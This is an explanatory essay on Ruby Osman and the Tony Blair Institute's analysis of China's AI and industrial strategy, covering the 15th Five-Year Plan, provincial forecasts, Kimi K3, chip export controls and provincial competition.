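# Ruby Osman on China's technology and AI strategy

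## Ruby Osman's work and how the institute reads Chinese policy documents

Ruby Osman is a policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the London organisation through which the former British prime minister advises governments, and she leads its work on China. According to *Ruby Osman*, an undated profile by the British Foreign Policy Group, she helps political leaders work out a China strategy and specialises in how changes inside China affect its dealings with other countries. She sits on the advisory board of that group, a think tank, and on the China committee of the Institute of Directors, a British business association. She earlier co-founded a think tank called the Oxford Silk Road Society. She has commented on China for the BBC, Reuters and the radio station LBC, and has written for Time, Newsweek and the South China Morning Post.

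Much of the institute's China work involves comparing what the Communist Party and the Chinese state publish with the previous versions to see what has changed. The institute bases its account of Beijing's plans for AI and industry largely on these comparisons.

Osman's signed article in Time is a smaller example of the same habit. The magazine published it on 1 October 2023 under the title *Bye Bye BRI?* (Shinn, 2023, *China's Three New Initiatives Will Shape Its Foreign Policy*). Osman argued that the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), the overseas infrastructure programme Xi Jinping announced in 2013, had always been more of a brand than a plan. Beijing never issued an agreed list of member countries or defined what counted as a project, and companies relabelled ventures they had already begun. In Angola and Ethiopia, Chinese lending had peaked before the governments signed their Belt and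 Road memorandums in 2018.

She then turned to three newer initiatives, on development, security and civilisation, and predicted that they would be central to Chinese diplomacy for a decade. As part of her evidence, she wrote that Xi's report to the 2022 Party Congress placed all three ahead of the Belt and Road, signalling to officials that they should start filling in the details. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* (2024) dates the Global Civilisation Initiative to 2023, after the Congress, so Xi could have promoted only two of the three there. The error does little harm to her broader argument, though readings of this kind depend heavily on small facts about order and timing.

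The Time article carries Osman's byline. She leads the institute's China work, but that does not make her the author of every text it produces. The claims in the 2024 paper, a 2025 commentary on provincial reports and a 2026 paper on China's new Five-Year Plan are therefore the institute's.

### The institute and its funding

The institute is very large for a think tank. The New Statesman's *Who does the Tony Blair Institute really work for?* (2025) reported that it had over 900 staff working in at least 45 countries. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, funded much of its growth, and his personal foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. Governments also pay the institute for advice, according to InfluenceWatch, a US website that profiles advocacy groups. Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative newsroom, reported that the institute had a turnover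 of $145.3 million. By comparison, Policy Exchange, a well-known London think tank, had an income of £4.3 million. The institute says Ellison is one of many major funders. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said that there was no conflict of interest and that the institute ringfences donations.

Former employees told the New Statesman that they worried about the influence Blair, and through him Ellison, could have on the regulation of AI. In the China papers, the money matters mostly for the Tony Blair Institute's main claim about Chinese AI policy, which is that Beijing gives the spread of AI through the economy at least as much weight as the invention of better models. *TBI strengthens Asia-Pacific leadership with appointment of Andy Ratcliffe as Managing Director* (2025) describes the institute's business in Asia as helping governments to reform and to adopt new technology,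 and the claim is obviously useful to an adviser in that business. The claim may still be right, and anyone who reads Chinese can check it against the public documents.

### How a Five-Year Plan comes about

A Five-Year Plan sets out China's national economic and social priorities, and the 15th covers 2026 to 2030. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing for “Changes Unseen in a Century”* (2026), officials begin preparing a Plan at least two years ahead and consult widely, including with academics and businesses. For the 15th Plan, they also took in more than 3 million suggestions from the public. Earlier promises limit what officials can write. The new Plan has to make room for more than 300 reform measures due by 2029, a peak in carbon emissions by 2030, and a looser goal of "socialist modernisation" by 2035.

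Party leaders oversee the drafting from start to finish. Some months before the Plan is due, the Party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior members, publishes its Recommendations, which set the Plan's political framing and priorities. These usually follow the fifth full meeting, or plenum, of the Committee's term, but in 2025 they followed the fourth because the third had met late and shortened the timetable. The legislature, the National People's Congress, then adopts the Plan in March, and ministries and provinces write their own plans to match. Although the legislature votes on the Plan, the Party has the last word on its content, so drafters can depart little from the published Recommendations. The institute therefore treats the Recommendations as the best available preview of the Plan, and could publish forecasts about the 15th Plan in February 2026, a few weeks before its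 adoption.

The Chinese word for these plans changed in 2006, from *jihua* to *guihua*, but English translations use "plan" for both. The institute reads the change as a move from prescription to guidance. The document was central to economic management in the old planned economy, whereas today's leaders use it to tell the rest of the state which goals matter most. The 14th Plan, which began in 2021, dropped the multi-year target for economic growth, although annual targets remain. Figures would matter most in a set of orders, but in guidance much of the message is in the ranking and wording, because lower-level officials use both to decide where to put money and effort.

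### Comparing one set of Recommendations with the next

The institute compared the 2020 and 2025 Recommendations, starting with the order of priorities. "High-level opening up", Beijing's phrase for selective openness to foreign trade, capital and skills, rose the most, from ninth to fifth. The institute also used the order of priorities to forecast that industrial upgrading would come first in the 15th Plan.

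It then looked for clauses with no counterpart five years earlier. Drafters carry most clauses over from one set of Recommendations to the next, so the institute treats any addition or deletion as a deliberate change of priority. One addition in 2025 was a call to extend "the reach and appeal of Chinese civilisation", which led the institute to expect more spending on persuading foreign audiences.

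Finally, it found that mentions of artificial intelligence quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and mentions of "self-reliance" almost doubled. Self-reliance is Beijing's aim of ending its dependence on foreign inputs that others could cut off.

These counts are decent evidence of a change in emphasis, because the same body wrote both documents for the same purpose and at the same point in the cycle, and every phrase in such a text has to get past many officials. But a ratio doesn't show how many mentions there were, since a rise from two to eight is a quadrupling and so is a rise from twenty to eighty. The counts also don't separate a Chinese decision from a worldwide trend. ChatGPT appeared between the two documents, and almost any government writing about its economy in 2025 would have mentioned AI more than it did in 2020. Word counts also don't show the size of a budget or whether a province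 will do as the centre asks.

Counting phrases can also miss changes in how they are used. The Tony Blair Institute found that "national security" was as prominent in 2025 as in 2020, but the drafters now tied it much more closely to technological self-sufficiency.

Translation can also mislead readers. The Chinese text of the 2025 Recommendations contains the word for "involution", the authorities' term for competition so intense that it wastes resources and destroys profits. The official English version uses "rat-race competition" instead, so searching it for "involution" finds nothing. According to the institute's 2024 paper, understanding Chinese party-state language takes specialist training as well as ordinary Mandarin.

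### Two forecasts for 2025

The Tony Blair Institute had used a similar method a year earlier on a shorter timescale. China's legislature and its top political advisory body meet each March for the Two Sessions, where the premier presents a government work report containing the growth target and main tasks for the year. Each January, the country's 31 provinces, municipalities and autonomous regions hold smaller versions and issue their own work reports, each with a growth target and a ranked list of tasks. Few of the regional reports appear in English. For *Inside China's Two Sessions*, published on 27 February 2025, the institute translated and analysed more than 60 of them, covering two years, and used them to predict what the premier would announce.

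The institute calls the growth target an "input function" rather than a forecast, because leaders choose a number to tell officials how hard to push and where to direct resources. They set a high number to encourage heavy stimulus and a moderate one to make officials more selective. Party leaders had fixed the 2025 figure in December 2024 at the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting that settles the next year's economic policy, but had not made it public. The provinces then set their own targets, taking their lead from the centre. The institute was therefore trying to work out the national figure from the behaviour of people well placed to know it.

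Provincial targets ranged from "around 4.5 per cent" in Qinghai to "above 7 per cent" in Tibet. A plain average would give those two thinly populated places the same say as the great coastal economies, so the institute weighted each target by the province's contribution to national growth in 2024. Three invented provinces show how the sum works:

| Invented province | Share of 2024 growth | 2025 target | Share × target |
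| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eastport | 60% | 5.0% | 3.00 |
| Midvale | 30% | 5.5% | 1.65 |
| Highmoor | 10% | 7.0% | 0.70 |
| Weighted total | 100% | | 5.35% |

The plain average of the three targets is 5.8 per cent. The weighted average is lower, at 5.35 per cent, because Highmoor has a high target but counts for only a tenth of the total.

Using the real targets, the institute got about 5.3 per cent and concluded that there was a strong chance of a national target of "around 5 per cent", the same as in 2024. Moving from 5.3 to "around 5" was a judgement, which the institute supported by noting that provinces had split fairly evenly between raising and lowering their targets, and that the word "around" would let leaders discourage excessive stimulus while leaving room for shocks from abroad.

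The 5.3 per cent figure is rough. The institute left Jilin and Shanxi out of its chart of targets for lack of data, and a target of "above 7 per cent" has to be counted as exactly 7. Weighting provinces by their contribution to last year's growth may also raise the result slightly. For example, if two provinces of equal size grew by 4 and 6 per cent last year, and each repeats its own rate as this year's target, meeting both targets would make their combined economy grow by 5 per cent. But the faster province supplied 60 per cent of last year's growth, so weighting by contribution gives 5.2. Weighting by the size of each economy would avoid this.

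The institute's second forecast was that boosting domestic demand, meaning spending by Chinese households and firms as opposed to exports, was almost certain to replace industrial modernisation as the top national priority. It came first in 19 of the 31 provincial reports, almost four times as many as in 2024. The institute also cited the reports' wording. Twenty-six provinces called for "special action" to boost consumption, up from one the year before, using a phrase more familiar from anti-corruption drives. The proposals were often modest. Yunnan and Chongqing wanted to promote culinary tourism, and Guangxi planned to use AI to target shopping vouchers.

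The institute counted provinces here instead of mentions, which is safer because a single province can account for most mentions of a topic. Of the 38 references to Taiwan in the 2025 reports, 34 come from Fujian, the province directly across the strait.

Both forecasts came true. Premier Li Qiang set a growth target of around 5 per cent in the government work report on 5 March 2025 and put domestic demand first among the year's tasks. The Tony Blair Institute also describes domestic demand as the short-term priority for 2025 in its later paper on the Five-Year Plan.

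The growth forecast deserves less credit than the other, because anyone who assumed that Beijing would repeat the previous year's target would also have been right, without translating anything. A better test would be to run the same weighted sum on the 2024 reports, which the institute had also translated, and compare the result with that year's target. If the gap were similar in both years, the 5.3 would be much more informative.

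The domestic-demand forecast was harder to make, since it predicted a change in the top priority. But the official summary of the December conference had named consumption and domestic demand as the first task for 2025, so the provincial reports confirmed a priority that was already public. They also indicated how widely the provinces had adopted it, and with what schemes. The reports cover only a single year, however. In the institute's reading of the Five-Year Plans, innovation stayed the overriding medium-term priority throughout. Mentions of "new quality productive forces", Xi's slogan for growth driven by innovation and advanced technology, almost tripled in the provincial reports in the same year that domestic demand ranked first.

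## AI deployment and the race with the United States

In its February 2026 paper on the 15th Five-Year Plan, the Tony Blair Institute argues that Beijing now puts spreading AI through the economy ahead of developing it. The argument starts from the order of priorities in the 2020 Recommendations, where innovation came first and industrial upgrading second. The institute expected the two to swap places in the new Plan, because leaders had spent five years building up China's science and technology and now wanted a material return.

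Industrial upgrading means using AI, robotics and other new technology to raise productivity. The institute expects Beijing to attempt this in every industry, including cheap consumer goods and declining ones. Countries that grow richer have usually let low-value manufacturing move to poorer neighbours, a pattern economists call "flying geese". China intends to keep those industries and automate them, which is bad for the countries that hoped to take them over. Vietnam, Brazil and Russia have already introduced measures against cheap Chinese imports.

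### Why deployment suits Beijing

The institute gives two motives. The first is resilience to trade and technology controls. If Chinese goods are cheap and good enough, other countries will keep buying them when the United States won't. The second is an ageing population. If machines do more of the work, output can keep rising while the workforce shrinks, so that China can, in the institute's phrase, "get rich even as China gets old". But the institute also lists youth unemployment among China's current troubles, and factories that need fewer workers will make that harder to fix.

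It then names scale, state capacity and energy as three Chinese strengths. Energy is the easiest to measure. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American AI companies warn of a growing shortage of power for data centres. China's advantage is still large, although the figure somewhat overstates it because about 80 per cent of the new capacity was solar and wind, which on average run well below their rated output.

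The institute also suggests that wide adoption could lead to more invention, because firms that use AI heavily produce data and learn what needs improving, but this part of the argument is less certain. Robotics is the most convincing case. Chan describes laboratories, set up with help from Chinese local governments, where human operators generate scarce training data for robots. A system for inspecting batteries is much less obviously useful for building a better general-purpose model.

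Finally, the institute thinks China could export affordable models together with cloud computing, 5G networks and robots, which would let it shape AI abroad even if American firms keep the better models. According to Chan, Chinese models have already overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also expanding their AI cloud services abroad. But a company can download Qwen and run it on American servers without buying anything from China. Selling models together with Chinese infrastructure and robots would give Beijing far more influence than the downloads do, but there is less evidence that customers want that combination.

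### Two versions of the claim

The paper's argument about the United States is stronger in the executive summary than in the body. In the summary, the institute writes that Beijing is "rejecting a US-style frontier 'race' in favour of deployment at scale". In the body, it describes a kind of competition that puts "as much emphasis" on diffusion as on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and says only that Beijing isn't "purely" pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

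A foreign government's plans would depend on which account of China's strategy it believed. If Beijing had rejected the race, it would spend little on giant training clusters and wouldn't much mind being a year or two behind. If it gives frontier development and adoption equal weight, it will compete at the frontier as hard as its chips allow while also pushing adoption.

Ten days after the paper came out, Olsen (2026) repeated the strong version of its argument in *Architectures of Intelligence*, an essay in the newsletter States of Play. He called the paper significant and wrote that Beijing no longer treats AI and robotics as frontier sectors to be cultivated. In support he pointed to China's roughly 30 per cent share of global manufacturing value added, more than the United States, Japan and Britain combined. That share is a good reason to think deployment would be worthwhile in China,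 but it doesn't show that Beijing has stopped cultivating frontier sectors, and the Plan adopted two weeks later contains a good deal of evidence that it hasn't.

### What the adopted Plan contains

China's legislature adopted the Plan on 12 March 2026, and the industrial-upgrading forecast came true. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Part Two covers the modern industrial system, directly after the opening statement of goals, and Part Three covers self-reliance in science and technology. *China's five-year blueprint set to fast-track tech adoption on factory floor* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, similarly described the Plan's aim as moving technologies out of laboratories and into factories. The forecast was fairly safe, however, because the Recommendations of October 2025 had already put the industrial system ahead of scientific and technological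 self-reliance.

The swap is also weaker evidence about AI than the institute's argument requires. Part Two is mostly about manufacturing and infrastructure in general, and covers steel, machine tools, power lines and flood control. The main programme for spreading AI, "AI+", is in Part Four, after Part Three's list of frontier projects, which includes high-performance AI chips and research on model design. Even within Part Four, the chapter on computing power, algorithms and data comes before the chapter on applications. Treating order as a guide to priority, as the institute does, would therefore put AI development above AI deployment. The order of the Parts more probably reflects a choice between industry and science as a whole, which can't settle whether development or deployment has priority in AI.

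The emphasis on diffusion is clearer in the numerical targets, although the best-known ones come from a document other than the Plan. None of the Plan's 20 headline indicators measures the use of AI. The closest is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which is meant to rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. China's State Council (2025) set the adoption targets in *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*, its instructions for the "AI+" programme. New-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030.

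The sentence setting these targets doesn't specify what the percentages refer to, so officials could count people, households or firms. Local governments are adopting the targets anyway. In July 2026, Chongqing's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026), repeated the 90 per cent target for 2030 and added a target of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industries. Beijing has set no comparable date for reaching AGI or matching American models, so local officials who want to please the central government have a numerical target for adoption but none for frontier AI.

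The drafters promise to encourage innovation in several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. It reads "exploring" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that ever larger models are the only route to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

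Specialists disagree about how ambitious China is behind that hedge. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across many sectors rather than pursue AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, had argued the previous October that the Party takes AGI seriously. It said the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty. On this view, government documents understate the ambition because the state leaves much of the work to companies.

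One cautious clause on AGI in the Plan does not show that AGI is at the centre of Chinese strategy, but a government that had rejected frontier AI would have had no reason to add it. The Plan also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. By the institute's own rule for reading new clauses, the AGI clause is evidence against the paper's executive summary, though the paper came out before the Plan. The milder claim in the body of the paper fits the Plan well.

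### Kimi K3

The mild version also fits better with what Chinese companies have done since. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It said it would publish these numbers, also called weights, on 27 July so that anyone could run and modify the model. Before the launch, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American executives and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then two of the best American models, in a test of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see.

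K3 also did well on office work. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models thousands of complicated files and asks for spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups. The results below come from its *Kimi K3* (2026). The rating is an Elo score, as in chess, and the last column shows the share of grading criteria each model met.

| Model | Developer | Elo rating | Criteria met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
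| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1574 | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1543 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1501 | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 1388 | 42.3% |

On the usual Elo scale, a 31-point lead means winning about 54 per cent of direct comparisons, so Fable 5 was only slightly ahead. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, had scored 816.

K3 was much weaker at hacking. British and American government testers published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. A single figure for China's lag, in months, does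 not show differences of this size. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had cautioned at the launch that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability in real work.

Moonshot is a private company, so K3 is only indirect evidence of what Beijing wants, but it fits both halves of the institute's milder claim. Moonshot built a huge model and tested it against the best American ones, which is hard to describe as staying out of the race. It also planned to give the model away, which is a way of spreading it.

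K3 fits the argument about cheap exports less well. Axios reported that it cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost more than Opus 4.8 to run on the office tasks and took nearly an hour on each. Both can be right if the 40 per cent refers to the price per unit of text and K3 produces much more text to finish a job. A business choosing a model for its staff would care about the cost of the finished job.

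In August, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) described Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals. American companies have since released stronger models. As of December 2026, the best public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind.

### Shortage or preference

Beijing may emphasise deployment because it can't get enough chips to beat the United States at frontier models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running together, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted exports to China of the best chips and the machines for making them. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much computing power, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts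 Compute Gap With US*. Chinese firms also have less money. Chan contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

The timing gives this explanation some support. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert views, notes that the 15th Five-Year Plan is the first since the United States and its partners imposed these chip controls. The previous Plan, which predated them, put innovation first. But the new Plan is also the first since the current kind of AI became popular, and there was much less AI worth deploying in 2020.

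Beijing's interest in applications also predates the shortage. Chan traces it to the 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government. The same plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Beijing wanted both applications and frontier AI then too.

A shortage of chips hurts deployment too, since every answer a model gives uses computing power. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. If Beijing wants AI agents in use almost everywhere by 2030, it will need an enormous number of chips to run them. Older and weaker chips are more useful for running models than for training them, and publishing the weights lets foreign users run the models on their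 own machines. So the shortage pushes China towards deployment, but less strongly than it first appears.

Chan thinks that the chip shortage and government policy both help explain China's emphasis on deployment, and the evidence supports him. How Beijing uses new chips should help to show how much each matters. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. If the government steers most of the new supply into giant training clusters, it emphasized deployment largely because it lacked chips, but if most of the supply goes to factories, hospitals and public services, it prefers deployment even when it has more chips.

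### DeepSeek's R1 and the export controls

The argument over chips became prominent in January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price. The Tony Blair Institute treats R1 mainly as a domestic event, calling it the most notable recent case of Chinese innovation. It thinks R1 strengthened the leadership's cautious confidence that youth unemployment and the property slump are manageable side effects of moving to growth led by innovation. Osman does not appear to have commented publicly on DeepSeek under her own name.

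People abroad argued about whether R1 showed that the export controls had failed. *DeepSeek's Disruption*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that it did. Washington had assumed that whoever controlled advanced chips controlled advanced AI, but DeepSeek built a powerful model with far less computing power. Chan adds a longer-term drawback. The controls pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips, and Chinese products took nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more. Some of that gain only reflects Nvidia's exclusion, because individual Chinese chips are still well behind Nvidia's. But Chinese chipmakers now have customers and revenue that they would have struggled to win in open competition.

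*What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, also published by RUSI, takes the opposing view and argues that DeepSeek's releases were not a turning point. The best evidence for this view is the hardware. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and Washington banned a year later. R1 therefore shows what a very good team could do with chips it had been allowed to buy, and is a poor test of the stricter rules.

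The controls may also matter more as models grow. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says they are meant to widen the gap in computing power between the two countries. According to the paper, training GPT-4 required about 25,000 chips, and experts estimate that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. DeepSeek's efficiency doesn't remove that gap, since an American laboratory can use the same methods on many more chips.

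Much of the disagreement is about what the controls were for. If Washington meant to stop China from building powerful models, R1 and Kimi K3 show that it failed. If it meant to slow China down, a lag of some months and a severe shortage of computing power suggest that it partly succeeded, although nobody can observe how far Chinese companies would have got without the controls. Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

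Chan also lists how Chinese laboratories have probably kept up: smuggled chips, computing power located overseas, more efficient models, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Tighter enforcement could make smuggling and the use of overseas computing power harder, and American companies are already working together against distillation. Neither measure can do much about the Chinese laboratories' efficiency gains, which Chan regards as genuine.

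## Self-reliance, provincial competition and skilled people

China's AI companies still depend on foreign technology, and the Tony Blair Institute sees ending that dependence as a central aim of the new Five-Year Plan. Beijing wants to keep trading without relying on other countries for anything essential, while making them rely on China for things they can't easily replace. The institute thinks success also depends on conditions inside China, especially whether provinces stop wasting money copying each other and whether the country has enough skilled people.

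### Rare earths and chipmaking tools

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China dominates their supply, so Beijing can halt a foreign production line by withholding small amounts of material, with little loss to its own exports. The institute says this power has helped China push back against American trade and technology pressure. It expects future restrictions to target particular countries or sectors. Beijing has already imposed new limits on Japan, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, commented on a possible conflict over Taiwan.

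China is the vulnerable side in chips because it lacks the most advanced ones and some of the software and machines for making them. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 report from the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that only one Chinese company, SMIC, could make seven-nanometre-class chips, and that Huawei had access to up to 70 per cent of SMIC's capacity. Other Chinese chip designers competed for the rest and relied on Western design software. No domestic supplier could yet provide the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

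The institute describes a race in which Beijing hopes to close its gap in chips before other countries close theirs in rare earths. Those countries have started working on their gap. In July 2026, NATO announced a raw-materials initiative involving 12 of its members, and the EU is reportedly preparing rules that would make companies buy critical components from at least three suppliers, not all in the same country.

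More spending may not speed up China's chipmaking much. The national chip fund has had three rounds worth 683 billion yuan in total. Officials intended the second round for the weakest parts of the supply chain, but according to MERICS much of it went into chip factories, as in the first. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls advanced chipmaking an engineering problem and says the state can do little more to speed up progress. The Plan nonetheless promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs. China can still buy foreign design software and high-purity silicon, which helps its chipmakers but leaves them exposed to further controls.

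### Opening up on Chinese terms

"High-level opening up" rose from ninth to fifth in the Recommendations, despite the emphasis on self-reliance. The institute explains that Beijing welcomes foreign involvement when it brings in capital, technology or skills and makes the rest of the world more dependent on China. A German company that builds machine tools in Shanghai, with Chinese engineers and parts, has far more to lose by leaving the Chinese market than one that ships them from Germany. Beijing also needs the money, since foreign direct investment fell by 9.5 per cent in 2025, the third annual fall in a row.

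The adopted Plan fits this reading. In EUCLERA's translation, it promises a shorter list of restrictions on foreign investment and trials of wholly foreign-owned hospitals, but also a China-controlled cross-border payment system for the renminbi. Opening up is sixth among the Plan's themes because a separate Part on digital technology comes before it.

The provinces' own five-year plans, published in June 2026, are better evidence because they are more specific. According to Trivium China's *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026), many provinces, especially in the manufacturing heartland, want to replace imported machine tools, industrial software and scientific instruments with Chinese ones. Yet Shanghai is seeking 300 new regional headquarters of multinational companies. Trivium also mentions a reported plan to let the largest Chinese AI companies buy a limited number of Nvidia's H200 chips,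 but only for training models. The companies would have to run the models on Chinese processors, which would guarantee domestic chipmakers a market.

### Why provinces copy each other

The institute attributes involution, the authorities' word for ruinous competition, mainly to the incentives of local officials, who respond quickly to signals from Beijing but coordinate badly with their neighbours. When the central government promotes quantum computing or advanced chips, even provinces with no relevant laboratories or suppliers join in.

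Suppose five provinces each build a chip plant, but customers need only the output of two. Every plant runs at 40 per cent of capacity and needs a subsidy of 500 million yuan a year to stay open. If one province closes its plant, it loses the jobs and tax revenue, while the other four plants gain its customers and can run at 50 per cent. So each province has a reason to keep paying, and together they spend 2.5 billion yuan a year on five plants when two would be enough. The waste is worse with advanced chips, because the plants must also share a small number of experienced engineers.

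Davey, in *China moves to unite national market to curb cut-throat competition at home*, traces these incentives to the 1980s, when the Party began judging local officials mainly on growth. A 1994 tax reform gave the central government a larger share of revenue, and local governments made up the difference by selling land-use rights to developers. When the property bubble burst, they turned to local companies, supporting them with tax breaks, subsidies and lenient regulation. Beijing sets the priorities, but the provinces provide most of the money. According to MERICS's *Domestic obstacles, global opportunities* (2026), the central government accounts for less than 10 per cent of public spending on industry in the main national budget.

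In AI, Schaefer describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether the area had enough electricity or customers. These scattered data centres compete for scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

### "In line with local conditions"

Beijing is telling provinces to build on what they already have. The Tony Blair Institute found that 21 of 31 provinces promised in their work reports for 2025 to develop "new quality productive forces", Xi's innovation slogan, "in line with local conditions", up from none in 2024.

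The jump is less impressive than it looks, because a count of zero was to be expected in 2024. Xi used the phrase at the Two Sessions that March, after the provinces had issued their reports for the year. The 21 provinces that repeated it were also showing the same responsiveness to Beijing that leads them to copy each other's industries. Xi was evidently still dissatisfied in July 2025, when, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025), he complained that new projects were always AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing them.

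A year later, all 31 provincial plans still listed AI as a priority, according to Trivium, while 28 listed semiconductors and 27 listed robotics. Trivium says China hasn't seen this much convergence in decades. But the plans differ more in their details. Within semiconductors, Anhui is concentrating on memory and advanced packaging, Hunan on power chips, and Liaoning on manufacturing equipment and specialist gases. On paper, this is close to the division of labour Beijing wants. If those provinces spend mainly on their specialities, it won't matter much that their plans list the same industries.

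### The four remedies

The institute expected four measures to change local incentives. All four are in the adopted Plan, which is unsurprising because the institute took them from the Recommendations.

Work on the "unified national market" has gone furthest. Its aim is to stop local governments from favouring local firms, for example by writing a bus tender that only the city's own factory can meet. Davey reports that China's main planning agency had revised or repealed some 2,300 local and regional rules since April 2025. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the legislature that open protectionism had declined significantly but some practices had become more concealed, according to MLex's *China reports 'phased' progress in building unified national market* (2026). The State Council was still proposing a dedicated regulation.

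Tax reform would deal with the motive for protectionism. Much of the local share of value-added tax goes to the place where a factory stands, so a province gains more from keeping a mediocre carmaker than from letting its residents buy better cars made elsewhere. The Plan promises to adjust the split between places of production and consumption. It also calls for collecting consumption tax closer to the final sale and gradually handing it to local governments. It gives no percentages or dates, and the provinces that would lose revenue have a strong reason to resist.

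The Beijing Municipal Government's *Action Plan for Stabilizing and Optimizing Utilization of Foreign Investment*, from July 2026, promises to "move faster" to issue lists of what local governments may and may not offer investors, so the lists were not yet out. Trivium nevertheless sees a hard clampdown on cash subsidies and tax breaks. Provinces now compete by offering cheap electricity, test sites and guaranteed buyers instead. Some of these offers are more useful than cash, but guaranteeing a local buyer is another form of protectionism.

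Changing how the Party assesses officials could matter most, because they compete for promotion. The Plan promises a "differentiated" system, which could in principle reward Qinghai for something other than semiconductors. However, MERICS notes in another analysis that the Plan's main indicators help shape officials' personal targets, and none of the 20 indicators tracks idle capacity, loss-making firms or duplicated investment, so an official who adds an unnecessary factory can still do well on the headline numbers.

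Beijing has also intervened directly in prices. In September 2026 it issued rules for calculating production costs, so regulators can identify firms selling below cost. An official quoted in Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) said the wider campaign was working but irrational competition remained prominent in some industries.

### How much waste Beijing will accept

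The institute thinks Beijing will tolerate a good deal of waste in strategically important new technologies but much less in mature industries such as steel and cement. The Plan supports this for chips and other frontier research. It calls for the "orderly exit" of inefficient capacity in traditional industries, but for risk-sharing and more funding in industries of the future. It also endorses "race-track" selection, in which several teams work on the same problem and the state backs the best. This duplication is deliberate, and it makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work.

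Being strategic does not protect every industry, though. The institute names electric vehicles and green energy as sectors where Beijing might accept high levels of waste. But Xi's complaint named new-energy vehicles, and Grünberg and Davey point out in *Four key points to keep in view* that the new Plan no longer singles out electric vehicles and solar panels for special support. Regulators have also reportedly barred local governments from building small data centres and required approval for larger ones. Beijing seems most tolerant of duplication where it might help China catch up. It has less reason to be patient where Chinese companies already lead or where duplication uses up scarce chips.

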